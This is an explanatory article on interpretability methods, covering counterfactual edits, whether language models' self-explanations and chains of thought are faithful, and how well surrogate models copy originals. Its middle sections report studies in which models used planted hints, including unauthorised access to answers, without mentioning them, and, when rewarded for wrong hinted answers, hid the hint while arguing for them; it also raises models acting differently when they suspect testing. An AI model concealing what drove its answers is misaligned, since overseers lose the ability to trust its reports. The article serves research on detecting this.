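On reviews, the two simplest methods clearly beat random choice for the task-trained model, but Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP did not. For the general-purpose model, all the differences were small, and on news no method consistently beat random choice. Integrated Gradients may have done worse because the researchers averaged only five points along the line, while its inventors recommended at least 20. The 50% limit also narrows the spread of results, because a text whose label never changes still counts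 as 50.

By the researchers' measure, the edits were much more realistic than deletions. They counted a text as off-distribution if the predictor gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. When they replaced the words that Kernel SHAP ranked highest in the reviews, 2% to 6% of the edited texts were off-distribution for the general-purpose model, compared with 81% when they erased the words and over 98% when they used mask symbols. Different editors also produced similar rankings of the importance methods, whereas different ways of deleting words produced conflicting ones. For the task-trained model, almost no altered text of any kind counted as off-distribution. This may reflect a limitation of the measure more than the realism of the texts, since training on a narrow task makes a model less sensitive to unnatural language.

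Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor might change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the predictor. Even with more realistic writing, the test would show where new words can change the prediction, which is not always where the old words caused it. For example, replacing "long" with "dreadful" in "a long film" may switch the prediction from positive to negative even if "long" had no influence on the original prediction.

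### What a faithful test requires

A counterfactual test accurately shows what a model does if the edit is realistic and changes only what the tester intends, the tester also changes features together, and the answers come from the model in use. These conditions can be hard to meet at the same time.

Unrealistic edits are a particular problem for images. Wachter and colleagues noted that their search closely resembles a known attack on image classifiers, which looks for the smallest change that makes a network mislabel a picture. The result is adversarial noise, tiny adjustments to many pixels that people can barely see. Someone testing the network's security needs to know that this noise would change the label, but that fact is nearly useless for explaining why the network labelled a photograph "cat", because real photographs of cats and dogs do not differ in that way. Wachter and colleagues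 concluded that researchers would need a better description of what real images look like before they could rely on counterfactual explanations for them.

A common remedy is to accept only counterfactuals that resemble real data, often called "plausible" counterfactuals. Altmeyer argues that insisting on this can lead people to trust untrustworthy models. The faulty loan model from earlier, score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·(2J − A), is an example. The applicant with a high income, no steady job and a short address history scores 0.2. Since A always equals J in the lender's files, a search limited to realistic applicants changes both, and the score rises to a sensible 0.8. The search never changes J alone, which would give a score of 1.4 and reveal the fault. Altmeyer proposes first looking for counterfactuals that are consistent with the model's behaviour, then using them in training so that the model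 learns to produce realistic ones.

The same example shows why a realistic edit may fail to isolate a cause. In the original loan model, changing J and A together also gives 0.8. A tester who stopped there could not tell which mattered, and an applicant might hear that both a job and a long address history were needed. The tester should also change each input separately. Changing J alone gives 0.8 and changing A alone gives 0.2, so the job made the difference. Isolating a cause is harder with text, because an editor that replaces one word may also alter the tone or meaning of the whole sentence.

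Trying every combination is easy with three yes-or-no features but impossible with 222, so a search can miss a change that would alter the decision. On the hospital data, DiCE found nearly all the counterfactuals when the researchers asked for one per patient, but only 68% when they asked for eight. Mothilal and colleagues' sufficiency measure therefore compares DiCE's success with a feature fixed to its success with every feature free, instead of treating each failure as proof that no counterfactual exists.

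Results for one model may not hold for another, even a closely related one. The importance methods that worked differed between the two versions of Gemma-2b that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested. DiCE as first published needs the model's gradients, which an outside auditor of a lender would not normally have. The auditor could search for counterfactuals on an imitation of the lender's model, but would have to run each one on the real model before telling an applicant that it would have changed the decision.

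## Do language models' own explanations predict what they will do?

A lender who tells an applicant "with a steady job, you would have got the loan" can check this by running the model on the changed application. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, gives it a paragraph about each applicant, and asks for a decision and a reason. Producing the reason takes little extra computation. The model refuses one applicant and says it did so because the applicant has no steady job. This is a self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it answered as it did. The model generates it like any other text, so it may not match what produced the decision. If it does match, it should help someone predict what the model will decide about similar applicants.

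A language model's self-explanation may be a justification written for the user or a chain of thought, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. Researchers test both kinds in two main ways. They add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions the hint, or they give the explanation to an observer and check whether it helps the observer predict the model's answers to modified questions.

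### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and co-authors drew wide attention to unfaithful chains of thought. Hase and Potts (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that the models in that study interpreted the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined.

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers built on that work by adding hints to multiple-choice questions for two models, the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, another was fake metadata containing the answer, and a third was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. The researchers first checked that the models used the hints, then looked for any mention of the hints in the chain of thought.

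On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude to use its chain of thought more on hard mathematics and coding problems raised its rate of mentioning the hint at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

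In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases. In most test settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time and often argued for the wrong answer instead.

This is good evidence of omission, because the tester deliberately planted one cause of the answer. It does not show how accurate the rest of the explanation is. Anthropic also acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and that the questions may have been too easy to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down its real reasoning to reach the answer.

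Counting how often explanations mention the hint is not enough, because an explanation could blame the hint whether or not it mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain another model's verdicts on moral disputes in which the user had already stated an opinion. Opus blamed the user's opinion every time, even when removing it made little difference to the verdict, so a test that only counted mentions would have given Opus a perfect score.

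*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a different objection, the vanishing signal problem. When a model ignores a hint, the tester learns that the hint didn't change its answer, but nothing about whether its explanations are accurate. As models get better at ignoring hints, the tester has fewer changed answers to examine, even if the models' explanations of their ordinary answers are no more accurate than before. Hints still changed some answers from the models that Hase and Potts tested. The six hints they used in training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 35% of exam questions, and six others did so on 16%.

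Arcuschin and co-authors found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Arcuschin's team asked leading models paired questions and looked for logical contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Each answer comes with an argument, and the two arguments cannot both be sound. Something other than the stated comparison, such as a habit of answering yes, may be producing the answers, or the model may have made a mistake in one of them. Tests based on contradictions have the same long-term problem as hints, since more capable models should contradict themselves less often.

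### Predicting the answer to a changed question

The second kind of test measures simulatability, and it needs no hint and no mistake. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied it to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave soon. The test works as follows:

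1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Five language models acting as predictors see the question, the answer and a changed question. Each predicts how the model under study will answer the changed question.
3. The predictors try again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model under study answers the changed question, which reveals who was right.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records about people, with numbers such as age grouped into ranges. For these, the changed question described another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. The researchers also required each group of similar records to contain a mix of real outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease. The seventh contained computer-generated moral dilemmas about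 car crashes, and the two dilemmas in a pair differed in how many people of each kind were involved.

Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as the patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40, produced by an earlier method that changed one feature at a time. Allowing two differences between records helps test whether an explanation captures features that act together, as income and jobs do in the loan model. Keeping the records similar prevents the test from depending on unrelated knowledge. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and its explanation is that the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer would need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which is not in the explanation.

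If the predictors are already right most of the time, the explanation has little room to help. The researchers therefore divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them, so

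normalised gain = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.35

The explanations removed about 35% of the errors, net of any new ones they caused. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the initial error rate can change how models rank. Explanations from the smaller GPT-5 nano raised accuracy by slightly more, 10.0 points, but the predictors started at a lower accuracy, 69.48%, so its normalised gain was 33%.

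All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model. Larger Qwen models had higher gains, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Allowing more reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but did not help GPT-5.2. For the Qwen models, the justification written for the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought, which was 5.4 times as long on average.

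A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question cannot reach a perfect gain. The researchers estimated that a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8% for the largest Qwen model and 91.0% for the largest Gemma model. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect gain in both cases.

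Despite these averages, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations counted as highly misleading even if all five predictors were already wrong before reading them, so some may have failed to correct errors rather than caused them.

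### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it reflects what the model did. To check this, the researchers took the top three models in each family and replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had been at the company for less than three years, while Claude's emphasised her entry-level job and her low salary for someone of her age and education. In the changed question, she had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' new answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong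 when they had the other model's.

On average, the difference was much smaller. It was largest for the GPT-5 models, at 4.3 points, where self-explanations had a normalised gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families. The smallest difference was 1.7 points, for Gemma. Explanations from other families therefore provided most of the benefit, although the models that wrote them were matched to the model under study only by having given the same answer.

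*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets the remaining difference as evidence that models have privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that an outsider lacks. The result shows that the explanations contain something specific to the model. But each substitute was another model's explanation of its own answer, written without studying how the first model behaved on similar questions. An outsider that had studied this behavior might have written a better explanation.

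### Odd behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues reached a less encouraging result with a different kind of question. They built CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour and then experiments to find its causes. CHIVE takes prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots and works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study.
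2. Have a second language model, the investigator, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and write a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in various ways, collect new responses to each version and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

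In one case, Gemma-3-27B's description of a piece of code gave the wrong output range for the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but the description gave 2 to 9. This kind of error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was still 57%. When the investigator kept the original names but removed all the surrounding code, it was 93%. The misleading names, rather than the surrounding code, were therefore a major cause of the error.

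The researchers took the measured effects of the edits as the truth, rather than the investigator's explanations, because many of the explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong. They used these effects to write claims, and each claim was that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying.

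Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 1,294 claims about Gemma from the transcripts alone. Its score was 0.814, which is the chance that it gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers next let it use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text:

- An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave a score of 0.810.
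- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, gave 0.808.
- A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into labelled features, gave 0.812.

None of the tools helped. GPT-5.5 also did no better with them, and the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. For the natural-language autoencoder, the output included the causal link for three of 479 true claims. Similar tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to have a hidden quirk. In those models the quirk often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas in CHIVE's cases the cause is part of the prompt. The predictor could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment it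 was meant to predict.

Karvonen and colleagues tested self-explanations as well as activation tools. They asked Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to explain what they had done, then gave the explanations to five predictors of varying ability. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either model.

CHIVE also found chains of thought that gave the wrong cause of a response or left the cause out. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, but in its chain of thought it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but Qwen described the peace-seeking Wilson of real history in 29 of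 30 responses. In 27 of them, the chain of thought did not discuss how to portray him. After the investigator gave the character a fictional name, the peace-seeking version appeared only three times.

### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks differ. An explanation of a decision about a patient record usually names some of the listed features, and the changed question alters one or two of those listed. An explanation of a mistake in a long conversation may not mention the detail that someone later edits. CHIVE also selects for unexpected behaviour, and a model that lacks a good account of its habits is most likely to fail on these cases.

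Even within *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the gain from explanations varied widely between tasks, so the positive average is weak evidence of how useful explanations will be on a new task. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes records but 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made predictions significantly worse, with a gain of −30.4%. The researchers also tested two models on written questions about social stereotypes and found gains of 9.4% and 2.9%.

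*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested self-explanations on another practical task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one product listed in two shops. The self-explanations were considerably less trustworthy than established post hoc methods, but those methods took too much computation to run routinely on large models. Teofili and colleagues therefore used self-explanations as first guesses to direct a post hoc search, which checked them against the model. The resulting explanations were about as good as those from the post hoc methods alone and took as little as a tenth of the computation.

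In two studies, explanations also helped weaker predictors more than stronger ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they raised the weakest predictor's accuracy by 11.9 points, from 65.0%, and the strongest predictor's by 4.8 points, from 79.4%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Explanations improved a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of that improvement may have come from the predictors answering more often, since they could decline to guess.

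The way Hong and Roth changed the questions also affected which explanations seemed useful. They replaced words with near-synonyms, changed "all" to "some", added background facts or altered an assumption behind the question. When they added facts, an explanation could add little for the stronger judge, because it was already right 62.7% of the time without one.

People gained much less. Hong and Roth asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers, and explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5% by the formula above. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, but some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. The study had few participants and found only a small improvement, so it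 is better evidence of overconfidence than of a real gain in accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues may have found no benefit partly because of what the observers already knew. Observers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* started with a question and a bare answer, whereas those in CHIVE started with the whole response, a description of the behaviour and how often it occurred. A long response may already contain most of what an explanation would add. A stronger observer cannot fully explain the result, because Karvonen and colleagues' weaker predictors did not benefit from the original self-explanations either.

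The gain from explanations also depends on the mistakes predictors make without them. Without explanations, the predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* expected the answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 18.2%. Its accuracy over all pairs rose by 10.9 points. If the answer stayed the same in at least half of the pairs, the reduction in this error accounts for more than 8 of those points. An explanation could reduce the error by correctly showing that the changed feature was unimportant, or by making the original answer sound firm, which would help even if the stated reasons were wrong.

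That second route would not have worked in CHIVE, where about half of the claims were true and half were false. For example, output from the natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that edits would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so these changes roughly cancelled out. A test of self-explanations would be more informative if it reported accuracy separately for changed and unchanged answers.

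### Training models to explain themselves

Hase and Potts used simulatability as a training target. For each question, they created a changed version, either by adding or removing a hint or by having a language model write a related question. A chain of thought passed if it enabled another model to predict the trained model's answer to the changed version. When a chain failed, the model under training rewrote it, for example to say that a hint had influenced the answer. They then trained the model towards chains that passed and away from those that failed. They did not penalise the model for following the hint.

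In one example, a user asked whether it was really a big deal that a person had eaten the last doughnut, which their husband had been saving. The user added that they didn't think it was. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and did not mention the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. The answer was the same, but a reader could now tell that it depended on the user's opinion.

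For hints, Hase and Potts scored the predictions with

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

An explanation that always attributes the answer to the hint scores zero, because it never identifies an uninfluenced answer. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On one dataset of logic problems, detection of the hint's influence rose from 12% to 87%, while fewer than 3% of uninfluenced answers were wrongly flagged. The improvement carried over to hints not used in training.

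The method was much less successful on ordinary changed questions, where accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets in the main experiment, the improvement came from the answers becoming easier to predict without the chain of thought. Training on hints did not help with ordinary questions, and training on ordinary questions did not help with hints. Training on hints also did little for hints that argued against an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one. The models had learned to report a certain kind of influence, which is useful if a developer is worried about that kind, but they had not become better at explaining themselves in general.

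Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models on a narrower task: answering yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Training on CHIVE's experiments improved the models' predictions about new conversations and about planted hints, which the training had not included. On new conversations, the trained models did about as well as Opus reading the same transcripts. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

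### From behaviour to process

A model that predicts its own behaviour may be using privileged access, or it may have learned its habits from examples, as an outsider could. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta. They trained each model on examples of its own behaviour and, separately, on examples of the other's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This shows that a model can predict its own behaviour well without detectable help from privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage for self-explanations, but the models and tasks were different, so the two results do not contradict each other.

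An explanation of the loan model can likewise predict its behaviour without correctly describing its process. The model ignores address history, but in the lender's files the people with a long address history were exactly those with a steady job. Suppose the explanation is that the model approves people with a high income and a long address history. An observer who believed it would correctly predict the decision on every past applicant, so if the changed questions came from the files, the explanation would have a normalised gain of 1. Only a question about someone with a steady job who has just moved house would expose the error. Using only real records keeps the questions sensible, but it excludes that question because the files contain no such person.

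Even correct predictions for every possible applicant would establish only which inputs lead to which outputs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and exclude claims about the model's internal computation. Renaming the parameters of randomNum showed that the names misled Gemma, but not where in the network they had their effect or why Gemma's training had made it vulnerable to them.

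For some questions about a model's reasons, there is also no obvious edit to the prompt that would settle the answer. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt would change many other things too. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers most need interpretability tools and self-explanations in cases like this, where they have no other way to check the answer.

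## What does a simpler copy of a model reveal about the original?

A lender that cannot interpret its model can distil it into a surrogate that people can read, such as a small decision tree. How much the tree reveals about the original depends on how closely their predictions match, and for which applicants.

A global surrogate covers every case the model handles, whereas LIME fits a new small model around each input. Making a global surrogate takes four steps:

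1. Collect inputs, real or artificial, and run the original model on each.
2. Train a readable model on the original's outputs.
3. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs that played no part in the training.
4. Read the surrogate.

The training step looks for

g = the model in G with the smallest average of loss(f(x), g(x)), for inputs x drawn from D

where f is the original, G is a family of readable models, D is the source of inputs and the loss measures how far apart two outputs are. The real outcomes, such as whether applicants repaid, appear nowhere in the formula.

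G is often a decision tree or a linear model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes two other options. A scoring system adds up small whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default at the end, such as "if no steady job, refuse; otherwise, if low income, refuse; otherwise, approve". This list gives the same decisions as the loan model, which computes score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·J and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Here I is a high income and J is a steady job, and the model ignores a long address history (A).

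### Extracting a tree from a network

An early and influential program for this purpose was TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in 1995. In an ordinary decision tree, each question divides the training cases into smaller groups, leaving very few for choosing the questions near the bottom. To address this shortage, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question, generating artificial ones when it ran out of real ones. It could do this because a trained network can label any number of new cases.

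To make an artificial case, TREPAN drew each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, while respecting the answers that led to the current point in the tree. It always extended the tree at the point with the highest value of

share of cases that reach this point × (1 − fidelity at this point)

so it worked first on the parts of the tree that caused the most disagreement with the network. Its questions could take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", which kept the trees short. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions and tested the program on four datasets. The table compares its trees with the networks and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned from the real outcomes. All figures are percentages of test cases.

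| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Fidelity varied more than accuracy. On promoters, the tree's prediction differed from the network's in one case in seven, and the tree classified the DNA correctly more often than it matched the network.

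TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. The overview *Single Tree Approximation* describes two later methods that also produce one tree for the whole model. One changes how TREPAN chooses its questions, to keep the tree small, and the other uses genetic programming to imitate a group of neural networks.

TREPAN's artificial cases affect which features end up in the tree. In the lender's files, A equalled J for every past applicant, so a tree trained only on those applicants could use either feature. TREPAN would draw J and A separately, so about half of its artificial applicants would have a steady job or a long address history but not both. Their scores would show that only the job matters. Drawing features separately can also create impossible cases, as shuffling does, and a tree limited to 15 questions might waste some on them.

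But Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test cases. On the lender's real cases, a tree that uses A and a tree that uses J would both have 100% fidelity.

### What a fidelity figure measures

For decisions, fidelity is usually the share of cases on which the surrogate and the original agree. For numerical outputs, a common measure is

R² = 1 − average of (f(x) − g(x))² / variance of f(x)

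which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always gives the original's average output.

The two measures can give very different results for the same surrogate. The linear model closest to the loan model over past applicants, using only I and J, is

g = 0.05 + 0.3·I + 0.3·J

The loan scores have a variance of 0.0675 and the average squared difference between the two models' scores is 0.0225, so R² is 1 − 0.0225/0.0675, or about 0.67. The simpler model, g, gives 0.65 to applicants with both a high income and a steady job, 0.35 to those with one of the two and 0.05 to those with neither. With the same threshold of 0.5, it still makes the same decision as the original every time. A report that gave only the agreement on decisions would hide that g is wrong about how the original works. In g, a steady job always adds 0.3, while in the original it adds 0.6 for people with a high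 income and nothing for anyone else.

A surrogate's rate of agreement with the original model also needs to be compared with a baseline. The loan model approved a quarter of past applicants, so a surrogate that rejected all of them would agree with it 75% of the time.

### Agreement on a sample and equality on every input

Suppose the lender's surrogate is the rule "approve if I and A", which matches the model on every past applicant. Later, more people start moving house for work, and A and J differ for 30% of new applicants, independently of income. The rule and the model now disagree whenever an applicant has a high income and A differs from J. If half of new applicants still have a high income, this happens for 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of all new applicants, so agreement falls to 85%. The rule and the model both refuse everyone without a high income, so all of the errors concern high-income applicants,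 for whom agreement is only 70%.

Testing the rule on more past applicants would have given no warning. A random sample can show that two models rarely disagree on cases from the same source. If they disagreed on 1% of such cases, the chance that 300 random cases would all match is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%, so 300 matches are good evidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%. But if the source contains no one with a steady job and a short address history, a sample of any size provides no evidence about such people.

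A proof can cover every possible input. The loan model has only eight, and running them all shows that the rule fails on two, when I = J = 1 with A = 0 and when I = A = 1 with J = 0. With 50 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a thousand trillion inputs, too many to try. Instead, someone who has both models' formulas can give them to a solver, a program that either finds an input on which the models differ or proves that none exists.

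Vidal and Ferry review many methods of this sort, including ones that compress a model without altering its behaviour. Their main advantage over ordinary training and testing is a guarantee that covers all the inputs in question. The main drawback is the computation required, since many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Better algorithms and hardware have made one important class of solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but scale remains a challenge. Craven and Shavlik mention an early method, published by Thrun in 1995, that verified whether a rule was consistent with a neural network but did not search for short rules.

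A proof also depends on which inputs the solver checks. If the lender added the constraint that A always equals J, the solver would correctly prove that "approve if I and A" is equivalent to the model. A report of such a proof should therefore state the assumptions about the inputs.

### A good copy can be a poor guide to the world

Even a surrogate with high fidelity may predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025) showed this in *Faithful to What?* by using medical insurance data to compare a small neural network trained on real costs, a plain linear model trained on the same costs, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the plain linear model 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67.

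The surrogate unsurprisingly did worse than the plain linear model, because training fits the plain model to the real costs and the surrogate to the network's predictions, including their errors. The surrogate also missed 8% of the variance in the network's predictions, and the network's whole advantage over the plain linear model was only 9% of the variance in costs. Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate failed to capture what made the network more accurate.

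This result undermines using a surrogate to learn what drives insurance costs, to explain why the network predicts them better than a simpler model, or to replace the network. A surrogate can still describe the network's own predictions. For example, an auditor can use one to check whether those predictions rise with age, provided its fidelity is high for the people in question.

One small network on one dataset shows that this can happen, but not how often. Craven and Shavlik found the opposite. Their extracted trees predicted real outcomes better than trees trained on those outcomes. The difference may come from the type of surrogate. Finding good splits for a decision tree takes many cases, and the network supplied them. A linear model has few numbers to estimate, so it gains little from extra cases.

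### New kinds of input

In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the data by income, and tested it on the lowest and highest 10%. For the lowest incomes, the linear surrogate's fidelity to the network fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. For the highest incomes, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. Anyone who monitored only fidelity would have missed the network's failure at high incomes.

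In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested models made by simplifying part of the original network's internal activity, rather than by training a new model on its outputs. Researchers often simplify networks this way to see how they solve a task. The original networks were small language models that had learned to close brackets in the right order. Their training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

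Such a network compares lists of 32 numbers to decide which earlier bracket to attend to. The researchers compressed these lists with singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions in which the numbers vary most. With only four directions kept, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often differed from the original, which remained almost perfect. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, but a version with eight directions did poorly at some depths where the original succeeded, such as 11 and 12.

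A second simplification made the network attend only to the bracket with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A researcher who studied it would have overestimated how well the original handles new inputs, rather than underestimating it as they would have with the compressed network.

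Friedman and colleagues found that the compressed lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer details that the original needed for unfamiliar patterns. The coarse information was enough for familiar patterns, much as address history was enough to predict the lender's past decisions.

A similar gap appeared in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. In those cases, simplifying one important component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on a language the network hadn't been trained on. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap, so not every change in the inputs reduces agreement. The networks were small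 and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so we can't tell from these figures how large the errors would be in a modern language model.

### Students that do not match their teachers

A readable surrogate may have low fidelity because it is too simple to express what the original does. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ruled out this cause by giving the student network the same architecture as its teacher, the original. The student could therefore have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same parameters.

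They trained each student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible labels, by minimising

−τ² · Σ σⱼ(z_t/τ) · log σⱼ(z_s/τ)

where z_t and z_s are the raw scores of the teacher and the student, σⱼ converts them into a probability for label j, and the sum runs over all labels. The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how much the less likely labels count. They then measured how often the two networks chose the same label for new images.

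On handwritten digits, the student and teacher networks agreed more than 99% of the time with enough additional images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% when the student had the same design as its teacher, even after the researchers added many artificial images. When the teacher was a combination of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

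Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used to train them, so seeing too few of the teacher's answers was not the whole explanation. In a smaller pair of networks, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. The researchers then set the student's starting parameters to a mixture of random numbers and the teacher's parameters. When the teacher's share was 37.5% or more, the trained student matched the teacher almost perfectly. With 25% or less, training settled on a worse solution. Much of the problem was therefore that ordinary training did not find parameters that matched the teacher, although they existed.

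Even when a student agrees with its teacher, the agreement may not come from copying. Two models with accuracies of 95% and 75% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they are unrelated, because both are right on at least that many. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained control students to imitate a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own students did. The same control would be useful for a readable surrogate. If a tree distilled from another accurate model matches the lender's model as well as a tree distilled from the lender's model does, the match reflects what accurate models have in common, and the tree's structure reveals little that is particular to the lender's model.

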